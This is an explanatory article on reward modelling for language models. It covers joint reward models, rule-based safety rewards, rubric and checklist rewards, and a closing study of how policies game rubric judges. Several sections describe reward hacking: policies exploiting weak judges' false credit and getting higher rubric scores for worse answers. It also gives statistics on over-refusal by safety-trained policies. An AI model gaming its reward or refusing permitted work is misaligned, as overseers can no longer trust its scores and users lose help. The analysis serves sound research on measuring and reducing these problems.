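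Their model, SMORM, is one network with two last layers, called heads. The first gives a single score s and learns from comparisons, and the second predicts the five HelpSteer2 ratings. Training minimises the sum of the two usual losses:

$$\text{loss} = -E\big[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\big] + E\Big[\sum_{k} (\hat{r}_k - r_k)^2\Big]$$

As before, y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other. Both parts of the loss adjust the network beneath the heads, whereas ArmoRM's network was frozen. The two datasets can contain different prompts. After training, developers can use the single score, the average rating, or the average of the two. In each case, the model processes the response only once.

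Joint training made both heads more accurate. The table shows RewardBench accuracy after training on 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2.

| Base model | Single score, trained alone | Single score, trained jointly | Ratings, trained alone | Ratings, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 64.2% | 71.0% | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 68.5% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 79.9% |

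Each joint model had more data than either model it was compared with, which partly explains these results. In a smaller test, Zhang, Liu and colleagues made the comparisons from HelpSteer2's ratings, so the joint model had no extra data. Its rating head still improved from 51.3% to 56.8%, though guessing would give 50%. An 8-billion-parameter joint model with a gating network like ArmoRM's matched ArmoRM's RewardBench score using 20,000 rated responses, compared with ArmoRM's 585,000.

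### Testing the joint model for reward hacking

In the main test, the reward models trained on one dataset and the policy on prompts from another, Unified-Feedback. All the reward models and the policy started from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The researchers kept only the HelpSteer2 responses that also appeared in the comparison data, so the joint model had extra labels but no extra text. They then optimised against each reward model using PPO on 20,000 prompts, without a KL penalty, and, separately, best-of-n selection on 1,000 prompts, with n up to 405, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 5.

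| Reward model | Reference reward under PPO | Reference reward in best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, a single-score model also trained to generate text | Rose | Fell as n grew |
| ODIN, with separate scores for quality and length | Fell | Rose slightly |
| Single-score and attribute models trained separately, then averaged | Rose steadily | Below the single-score baseline |
| Joint model | Highest | Highest |

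Under PPO, averaging the two models' scores resisted reward hacking better than GRM and ODIN, two methods designed for that purpose. In best-of-n selection, however, the average did worse than the single-score model alone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to giving equal weight to the attribute model, which was too inaccurate. For example, suppose the single-score model gives the better of two responses 1.0 and the worse one 0.6, while the attribute model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The averages are 0.6 and 0.7, so selection picks the worse response.

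They don't explain why the same weakness did less damage under PPO. This may be because best-of-n chooses among ordinary responses, where accurate ranking matters most, while PPO without a penalty can push the policy far towards exploiting any consistent flaw. A weak second model would add ranking errors but could still stop the policy from exploiting a flaw that the two models didn't share.

The joint model's single score did about as well as the average of both its heads. The ratings had therefore helped mostly during training, by changing the network that both heads share. To see how, the researchers used the joint model to rate the trained policies' responses. By its ratings, training against the ordinary single-score model had raised complexity and verbosity but lowered helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while training against the joint model had raised all five. The first result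 matches the familiar bias towards length, but the ratings came from one of the two models being compared.

The joint model also did best when the policy's prompts came from the same dataset as the comparisons. When PPO trained the policy against the single-score model, the reference reward rose slowly and then fell, but it kept rising with the joint model. With reward models built from the stronger Mistral model and tested on unfamiliar prompts, the single-score baseline showed no clear hacking, though the joint model still scored higher. The joint model's protection against hacking may therefore matter most for small reward models, which Gao and colleagues found easiest to overoptimise. A KL penalty might also narrow the gap.

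The reference reward is a learned preference model with 7 billion parameters, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, so it may have learned that dataset's biases. As a second check, GPT-4o compared the final answers to 500 prompts. It preferred the policy trained with the joint model's single score 76% of the time over the policy trained with the baseline, and 70% of the time over the policy trained with GRM. However, GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail, and the win rates aren't corrected for length.

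### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why the single score might be enough. Their theorem says that a response with a high single score can't have a very low average rating:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat{r}_k(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

K is the number of ratings, and c and ε are constants that depend on the data and the network. If c is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, the average rating must be at least 0.8 when the single score is 2, and at least 1.3 when it is 3.

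The theorem mainly assumes positive correlation, meaning that the ratings, taken together, rise in the direction that separates preferred responses from rejected ones inside the network. This is reasonable for HelpSteer2, since people usually prefer helpful and correct answers. If the correlation were zero, c would be zero too, and the guarantee would be the same for every response. The theorem also assumes that both heads have reached their best possible fit. Its proof replaces the Bradley-Terry penalty with a squared error and assumes that this doesn't change the direction of the solution, which is true only in special cases.

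Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only a minimum for the average rating, so high verbosity could make up for low correctness. A higher single score raises the minimum, but the response with the higher score can still have the lower average. The researchers give no estimate of ε, and a large value would make the minimum too low to be useful. Most importantly, the ratings in the theorem are the model's own predictions. If a policy produces text that misleads the shared network, both heads can be wrong together, as the members of an ensemble can share a mistake.

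### Evidence from 2026

Later work supports some of these findings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar best-of-n test, also with n up to 405, on a different kind of reward model. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model again had the highest proxy reward and the lowest reference reward. The confirmation is only partly independent because both tests used the same 7-billion-parameter reference model.

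*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) combines ratings and comparisons in one network, as SMORM does, but predicts a range of possible values for each rating. It argues that people disagree even about a single attribute and that a reward model should preserve this disagreement instead of averaging it away. HelpSteer2, by contrast, used filtering to reduce disagreement.

Two papers on image generation are relevant to the weakness of the averaged pair. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) proposes that weak reward models are generally easier to hack because their scores depend more on superficial features. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), an image model trained to include the requested objects learned to leave out the background. Adding a second reward for human preference produced richer scenes and delayed such shortcuts. They could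 still dominate after long enough training, so the paper recommends stopping early.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) explains how this can happen even when each individual score is accurate. It defines hacking as a property of the combined reward, present when every policy that maximises it is truly worse than some policy that earns less of it. Accurate ratings with badly chosen weights meet this definition. So does almost any imperfect reward, because the definition applies to policies that maximise the reward, however much training it would take to reach them.

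## Rules and rubrics checked by a language model

Sparrow's rule classifier and Nvidia's attribute models both learned their standards from thousands of human ratings. When a developer changes a rule, some of those ratings go out of date. A language model that can follow written instructions avoids this problem, because the developer can give the model the new rule and ask whether a response follows it. A model used this way is called a judge. People still write the rules and check a sample of the judge's answers, but they don't have to rate thousands of responses.

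### Early uses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* applied this idea to harmlessness in 2022, training an assistant with a short list of written principles, called a constitution, and no human labels for harm. A language model used the principles to revise responses and to pick the less harmful of two responses, and a reward model learned from those choices. Anthropic wanted a less evasive assistant, principles that anyone could read, and a way to change the assistant's aims without collecting new labels. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy's reward came from the reward model, which may have learned the principles imperfectly.

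The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used "rule-based reward models" during training. These are GPT-4 classifiers that sort the policy's responses into categories, using only a written rubric and no special training for the task. One rubric has four categories: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (such as an evasive one), a response with disallowed content, and a safe response that doesn't refuse. The category determined an extra reward on some of the training prompts. On prompts known to be safe, for example, OpenAI could reward GPT-4 for not refusing.

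### Turning a safety policy into a reward

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a more detailed version of OpenAI's method. This version starts with a content policy that sorts unsafe requests into categories, which in the paper's example are erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behaviour policy then specifies how the model should respond to each category.

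| Response type | Desired behaviour |
|---|---|
| Hard refusal | Apologise briefly and say that it can't help |
| Soft refusal | Decline with more care, for example by acknowledging the feelings of a user who asks about self-harm |
| Comply | Answer helpfully |

The "comply" type includes requests that only look unsafe, such as a request to classify a hateful text. An overcautious model might refuse these.

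Next, the researchers broke the desired behaviour into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "expresses inability to comply" and "contains judgmental language". They had found that language models are more accurate on small questions like these than when they grade a response against a whole policy. Written rules then rank responses by which propositions are true. For a hard refusal, a response that refuses without being judgmental ranks highest, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and a response that provides the forbidden content ranks lowest.

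The judge reads the conversation and one proposition and answers "yes" or "no". As with Sparrow's classifier, the probabilities of the two words give the probability that the proposition is true, but this judge works only from a prompt with instructions and a few examples. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the prompts. The method needs a large judge. On those responses, a judge about the size of GPT-4 was right 93.6% of the time, one trained with roughly 0.5% as much computation was right 74.8% of the time, and the smallest was right 43.8% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

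The probabilities become features, the inputs to a simple formula for the reward:

$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{RM}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here p is the prompt, c is the response, R_RM is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, φ_i is a feature and w_i is its weight. There are about 20 features for each response type. A few estimate whether the response belongs to a class, such as "ideal", by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions. If the estimated probability is 0.95 that a response refuses, 0.10 that it is free of judgmental language and 0.98 that it doesn't comply, the product is 0.09. One bad trait is therefore enough to give a response a low "ideal" score, although the total reward is still a sum.

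Setting the weights requires responses with a known ranking. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote a set of responses to order. For a request that should get a hard refusal, the set might contain an ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one response with the forbidden content. Automatic checks confirmed that each response had the intended traits, and the model tried again if it didn't. The fitting procedure then chose weights to minimise a hinge loss, which for each pair is

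$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{total}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

where c_a should rank above c_b. The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point. The Bradley-Terry penalty, by contrast, always rewards a larger lead.

The following example has three features and invented numbers. The weights are 1.5 for refusing, −1.5 for judgmental language and −1.5 for complying.

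| Response to a dangerous request | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgmental | Complies | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.52 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.47 |

The helpfulness score alone ranks the full answer first, but the total score puts the three responses in the right order. The judgmental refusal leads the full answer by only 0.80, so that pair still has a loss of 0.20 and fitting would keep adjusting the weights. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

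Each feature is between 0 and 1, so with these weights the rules can contribute a difference of at most 4.5 points between two responses. If the policy found a dangerous answer whose helpfulness score was more than 4.5 points above the refusal's, the dangerous answer would get the higher total. The fitted weights are therefore reliable only while helpfulness scores stay in the range that the synthetic responses covered.

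Before training a policy, developers can test the combined reward by counting how often it ranks a worse response above the ideal one on held-out data. The helpfulness model alone did not separate ideal refusals from judgmental ones or from forbidden content. Adding the rules greatly reduced ranking errors for all three response types.

### Comparison with human safety data

Mu and colleagues compared their method with two ordinary RLHF policies. One used only helpfulness data. The other used ratings from annotators who had worked with similar instructions for months and who scored four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* gives a simplified example of such a scale for hard refusals, in which a short apology with a statement of inability gets 7, each fault such as judgmental language lowers the score by one point, and disallowed content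 gets 1.

Researchers on the team then judged responses from the three policies without knowing which policy had produced them. The prompts came from XSTest, a test of overcaution that includes harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

| Policy | No disallowed content | No unnecessary refusal | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
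| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it counts an unsafe response and an unnecessary refusal about equally, which many developers would not do. Compared with the human-data policy, the policy trained with Rule Based Rewards had 12.3 percentage points fewer unnecessary refusals and 2.7 points more unsafe responses. A developer who considers a point of unsafe responses more than 4.5 times as bad as a point of unnecessary refusals should prefer the human-data policy.

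The lead of Rule Based Rewards over the helpfulness-only policy, 97.1 to 95.8, is small enough to be due to chance. The difference is larger on real user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 rated 85.7% of the helpfulness-only policy's responses to these prompts as safe, compared with 95.2% for Rule Based Rewards and 98.8% for the policy trained on human safety data. This result is also better evidence than OpenAI's internal automated test, which used the same propositions as the reward.

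The policy trained on human data was overcautious partly because its data had gaps. In the first version, only a third of the prompts that should have been answered had a low-rated refusal among their responses. The reward model scored refusals almost the same as helpful answers, and the policy refused every safe prompt in the test, although safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. Mu and colleagues added bad refusals to the data and retrained, and the table shows the corrected version. Annotators can also share a bias. Some preferred responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere.

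Rule Based Rewards needed far fewer human labels. When the researchers cut the human safety data to the same 518 responses, the policy did slightly worse on both measures than either full method. The comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets, and it leaves out the work of writing the policies, propositions and prompts. The synthetic ideal responses were also used for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so the reward may not account for all of the results.

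### What changed from Sparrow

Mu and colleagues describe Sparrow as the closest earlier work, but say it depended on more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations, while their method uses a language model's judgements. They also fit the weights so that the total reward ranks responses correctly, whereas Sparrow gave all its rules the same weight.

Fitting also lets the rules compensate for a particular reward model's tendencies. When the researchers added the rules to the overcautious reward model trained on human safety data, the policy's unnecessary refusals fell by 16%. With a reward model trained on outdated safety data, they fell by 10% and safety improved. Sparrow's reward would have to be adjusted by hand to make the same correction.

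Another difference is that there is no trained rule model between the written rule and the reward, so a developer can fix a badly worded proposition by rewriting it and refitting the weights. But people see fewer of the responses, and Mu and colleagues warn that a judge may magnify a language model's biases. They also limit their claims to behaviour that can be divided into explicit, easily judged propositions. Refusals suit this well because a good refusal looks much the same for many requests, whereas a good medical answer depends on the question.

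### A rubric for each prompt

A rubric reward handles this by giving every prompt its own list of weighted criteria. The judge decides whether the response meets each one, and the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where x is the prompt, y is the response, w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria that describe errors have negative weights. Dividing by the sum of the positive weights gives a perfect response a reward of 1, however many criteria the rubric contains. With a single criterion, such as a correct final answer, the formula becomes an ordinary verifiable reward.

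One example in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The standard formula gives a total of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The table uses five of the rubric's seven criteria, with their original weights. Response A calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Response B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but omits the calculation.

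| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | No | Yes |
| Notes that the base deficit shows severe acidosis | 2 | Yes | No |
| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risk | −1 | Yes | No |

A scores (5 + 2 − 1)/16 = 0.38 and B scores (5 + 4)/16 = 0.56. The better answer scores higher, but A still gets more than a third of the full reward even though it recommends about five times the safe starting dose. Its dangerous omission lowers its score by only 0.06.

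In training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these weights with 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They phrased pitfalls positively, so a response earns the 0.9 by avoiding the error. With the same five criteria, A earns 1.3/3.9 = 0.33 and B earns 2.6/3.9 = 0.67. The gap is almost twice as wide as before, mainly because the pitfall counts for much more.

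The published rubrics word their pitfalls inconsistently, so anyone who reuses them has to check the wording. A language model wrote both the bicarbonate rubric and a chemistry rubric. The bicarbonate rubric gives −1 to a description of the error, while the chemistry rubric gives −1 to a statement that the answer must avoid an error. A judge that marked the chemistry criterion as met would lower the reward of a correct answer. The chemistry rubric also awards 4 points for explaining "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled version of "emulsifiers" in the original question.

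### Testing rubrics as rewards

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics, usually from a reference answer, and the rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, using GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses.

The researchers tested two ways of using a rubric. In the explicit version, the judge checks each criterion and the weighted formula combines the results into a reward. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and rates the response from 1 to 10. The main baseline was a judge that used the same scale without a rubric. Policies trained with the implicit version beat this baseline by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians,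 and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond result is useful evidence because the test has fixed answers and doesn't reward a policy for writing to a rubric.

A further experiment trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
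| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points. A rubric written without a reference answer raised it by 8.1, and a rubric based on one raised it by 12. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat rating with a reference answer, but a lead of 0.3 points doesn't support that. Rubrics written by a model did about as well as human ones when the model had an expert's answer to work from.

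The details of the rubric mattered less than the researchers expected. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, and removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. The researchers suggest that a language model can't easily predict which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls it lists seldom apply. A fixed list of general criteria for all prompts, such as conciseness and correct information, worked worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

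The implicit version also did best overall, so the most successful rubric reward was again a single number that a model produced after weighing everything together. The explicit formula lets a developer see which criteria produced a reward, while the implicit version shows only what the judge read and not how much each criterion counted.

Rubrics made all the judges tested, which varied in size, more accurate at telling a physician-approved answer from a deliberately worsened copy, and the smaller judges gained the most. Using a smaller judge could reduce the computation needed for training, because the judge must evaluate every response in the training loop. Training can also improve a small judge. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to write and apply rubrics averaged 70.1 on tests of reward models, compared with 57.7 for the original model prompted to do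 the same.

### Checklists against learned reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) directly compares rubrics with the kinds of reward model described earlier. Its rubrics are checklists of yes/no questions about whether a response follows the user's instructions. A language model reads several responses of varying quality, lists the ways a response could fail, and then writes the questions. Checklists written this way were more effective than those written from the instruction alone. The model also gives each question a weight from 0 to 100.

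The researchers made checklists for 130,000 WildChat prompts. A 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored each response from 0 to 100 on each checklist question, and they averaged 25 scores per question to reduce noise. Language models are unreliable at tasks like counting letters, so for some questions the model also wrote a small program that checked the response and gave it 0 or 100. The researchers averaged this score with the model's own. They then kept only the 40% of response pairs that differed most on at least one question, and used direct preference optimisation to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs, with the higher-scoring response as the preferred one.

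One of their examples shows why two kinds of check help. The user asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and one response is a jumble of several languages. A judge without a checklist and the checklist's program each gave 100 to both the jumble and a correct translation. The judge with the checklist gave the translation 95 and the jumble 0.

The table compares training with checklists to training with two learned reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and to training with the same 72-billion-parameter judge but no checklist. InFoBench and FollowBench test detailed instructions, and Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general helpfulness.

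| Training signal | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | **55.1** | **41.5** |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | **84.1** | **75.3** | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Checklists were the only signal that improved scores on every benchmark in the study, but the paper's title overstates the results. Skywork, a single-score reward model, did better than checklists on both tests of general helpfulness, and much better on AlpacaEval. The advantage of checklists is clearest for prompts with several specific requirements. Responses improved most on constraints about content, such as an instruction to consider inflation when discussing interest rates.

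The judge without a checklist is the most informative comparison, because it used the same large model, a nearly identical prompt and the same 25 scores. Training with it gave worse results on all four tests than training with the checklist. The results were also worse than the starting model's, though by only 0.3 points on Arena-Hard. This is good evidence that the written questions helped, and not only the larger model behind the judge.

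Checklists were less useful for a model without earlier instruction training. It met all the FollowBench constraints 51.7% of the time when trained with checklists, compared with 55.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat. Grading the responses also took a lot of computing time, about four days on eight high-end GPUs. Averaging five scores instead of 25 cut the time by more than half, but made the results on FollowBench less consistent. Checklist scores were a poor guide to which of two responses was safer, and Viswanathan and colleagues say that the method can't replace safety training.

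### Extracting rules from preferences

A person or a model can derive a rubric from preference comparisons that developers already have. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) gave 256 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to justify the preferred choice in each pair. The model then extracted general rules from its chain of reasoning and merged overlapping ones, which cut the list to 1–2% of its original length. One of the remaining rules is that a response should balance thoroughness with brevity.

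During training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge checked each response against every rule. The total reward, before the KL penalty, was

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) + 10\,\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i\Big) - 7.5$$

where r_θ is an ordinary learned reward model's score, K is the number of rules and s_i is 1 if the response satisfies rule i. The factor of 10 brings the rule score up to the scale of the learned score. The constant has no effect on training with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each response's.

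The resulting policy had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, compared with 16.8% for the best baseline. Wang and Xiong report this as a relative improvement of 28.6%. However, their judge approved a response only if it was concise as well as satisfying the rule. Without the conciseness requirement, the win rate was 16.5%, or 14.5% if they also removed the scaling. Most of the gain may therefore have come from that requirement. Two baselines that discouraged length in other ways did not achieve the same gain, so the combination of conciseness and rules may matter. Training with a judge that checked only for conciseness would help separate its effect from that of the rules.

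The rules seemed to slow overoptimisation. In training over two passes of the data, ordinary GRPO got worse after about 50 steps, but the policy with rules did not. A baseline tuned to control length also held up on the UltraFeedback test but scored about 5 points lower on AlpacaEval. These checks used only 128 prompts each.

The judge is also not fully consistent. When it was asked the same question 100 times with random sampling, its more common answer came up 84% of the time on average. Wang and Xiong consider this high, but about one answer in six still went the other way. They turned off random sampling during training, which makes the judge's answers repeatable but not necessarily correct.

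*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a new rubric for each question. For systems that research a topic and write a report, these rubrics led to better policies than general human-written rubrics or rubrics written by GPT-5. *Rubricon* (2026) also compares rubric generators, by training the same model on HealthBench prompts with each set of rubrics and scoring the results with expert-written rubrics. It finds that rubrics a model has revised twice work better.

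### Use by developers in 2025 and 2026

Rubric rewards have moved from research into regular training. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage of post-training. Developers often combine verifiable rewards with rubric-graded ones. A program can confirm that a final answer is correct but can't detect faulty reasoning that led to it by chance. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise such reasoning in mathematics.

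*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations. A judge gives each response 0, 0.5 or 1 on every rubric criterion, so a partly complete answer can earn partial credit. Training raises the expected rubric score.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists some of the larger Chinese models, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, as using rubric-like criteria. It relies on the developers' technical reports and notes that these often describe the practice only in part. DeepSeek-V4's report mentions rubric-guided data for reinforcement learning and a generative reward model, which writes out its judgement, for tasks that are hard to verify. GLM-5's report lists criteria for chat and role-playing data, including creativity and consistency over long dialogues. This is weaker evidence that rubrics supplied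 the reward.

Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also uses a generative reward model instead of a Bradley-Terry one, citing earlier findings that generative models generalise better and reduce the risk of reward hacking. Nvidia trained the reward model with reinforcement learning on human preference data and synthetic safety examples, so its standards come at least partly from people's choices, as InstructGPT's did.

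## How rubric rewards are gamed

A policy can raise its rubric reward in two ways without writing better answers. The judge may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or an answer may meet the criteria and still be poor because the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures these problems separately. It comes from Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues had tested rubrics as rewards.

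### One judge for training, three for checking

One study trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The training reward came from a single judge, which was GPT-4o-mini (cheap and fairly weak) in half the runs and GPT-OSS-120B (a stronger open model from OpenAI) in the other half. Every 25 training steps, three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts with the same rubrics. Their grades produced a reference reward that was not used in training. The training and reference rewards were computed from the same answers, rubrics and formula, so any gap between them came from the judges.

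Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority of the three checking judges on 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were crediting criteria that the majority judged unmet. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%. Wrongly given credit matters more during training, because the policy earns reward for whatever triggers it.

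To find out how much of the policy's progress was false credit, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of new credits, counted by weight, that all three checking judges reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in F_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in N_t} w_c}$$

Here N_t is the set of new credits at checkpoint t across all the test prompts, F_t is the subset that all three checking judges reject, and w_c is the weight of criterion c. Suppose four new credits have weights 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the one with weight 4 is the only one that all three judges reject. The exploitation rate is then 4/12, or 33%.

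| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising throughout. The reference reward in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, but then stalled and ended at 0.36. By then, most of the new credits were false. The exploitation rate rose similarly in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

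The steady rates for GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret. New credits are often borderline cases, which a judge would sometimes get wrong even if the policy had learned nothing. Some of the rejected credits may also be correct. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the three checking judges did, while GPT-4o-mini did worse. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it, but a steady rate doesn't show that the policy was learning to exploit the judge's errors.

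Results were similar on HealthBench, which has its own rubrics. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The paper says this lost a quarter of the gain, but the loss calculated from its scores is about a fifth. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

### Three ways that judges give false credit

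The four main runs produced 53,447 false credits. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and described what went wrong in each, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. The examples in the table are invented and concern a question about a blood-pressure drug.

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | Answer that gets false credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | Names two side effects and says which one needs urgent care | Names two side effects |
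| Unstated content credited | 34.6% | Warns against stopping the tablets suddenly | "Take one tablet every morning." |
| Loose topical match | 29.4% | Explains that grapefruit juice can raise the level of the drug in the blood | "Your diet can affect your treatment." |

The grading instructions required every judge to credit a criterion only if the answer met all its parts, so most errors of the first type violated an explicit instruction. The instructions made an exception for lists that begin with words like "such as" or "including", where one example is enough, so a judge has to decide whether each list gives requirements or examples.

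GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. The policy seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more often, without finding new ones. Rubric writers could reduce the first type by splitting compound criteria, which would also give partial credit for partial answers. The sorting assumes that the checking judges, including GPT-5.4, were right.

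### Finding the stopping point without a judge

Three frontier judges are expensive to run at every checkpoint, and under the weak judge the training reward never showed when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers, and calculated how probable those answers would be if the policy could not see the rubric. They call the result the self-internalization gap:

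$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{1}{|y|}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

where x is the prompt, C is the rubric, y is an answer written with the rubric in view, and |y| is its length in tokens. Δ is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the answers it would write if it could see it. In all four main runs, Δ followed the reference reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. Each setting had only one training run, so the signal needs more testing before developers rely on it.

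In the same test, the starting model could already meet most of the medical criteria when its prompt included the rubric. It earned a reference reward of 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. Training with the weak judge never raised the reward without the rubric above 0.38. Much of the policy's task is therefore to learn which criteria a rubric is likely to include, and mentioning more things is an easy way to raise its chance of meeting them.

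### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

To look for problems that a better judge can't fix, the researchers compared the starting model with the medical policy trained under the strong judge. The three frontier models judged each pair of answers to 500 prompts with the rubric and, separately, without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

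The judges who had no rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require an answer to be correct or to leave something out had 8.6%. It's much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than every way it could mislead or ramble. Sparrow's list of harms had gaps for a similar reason.

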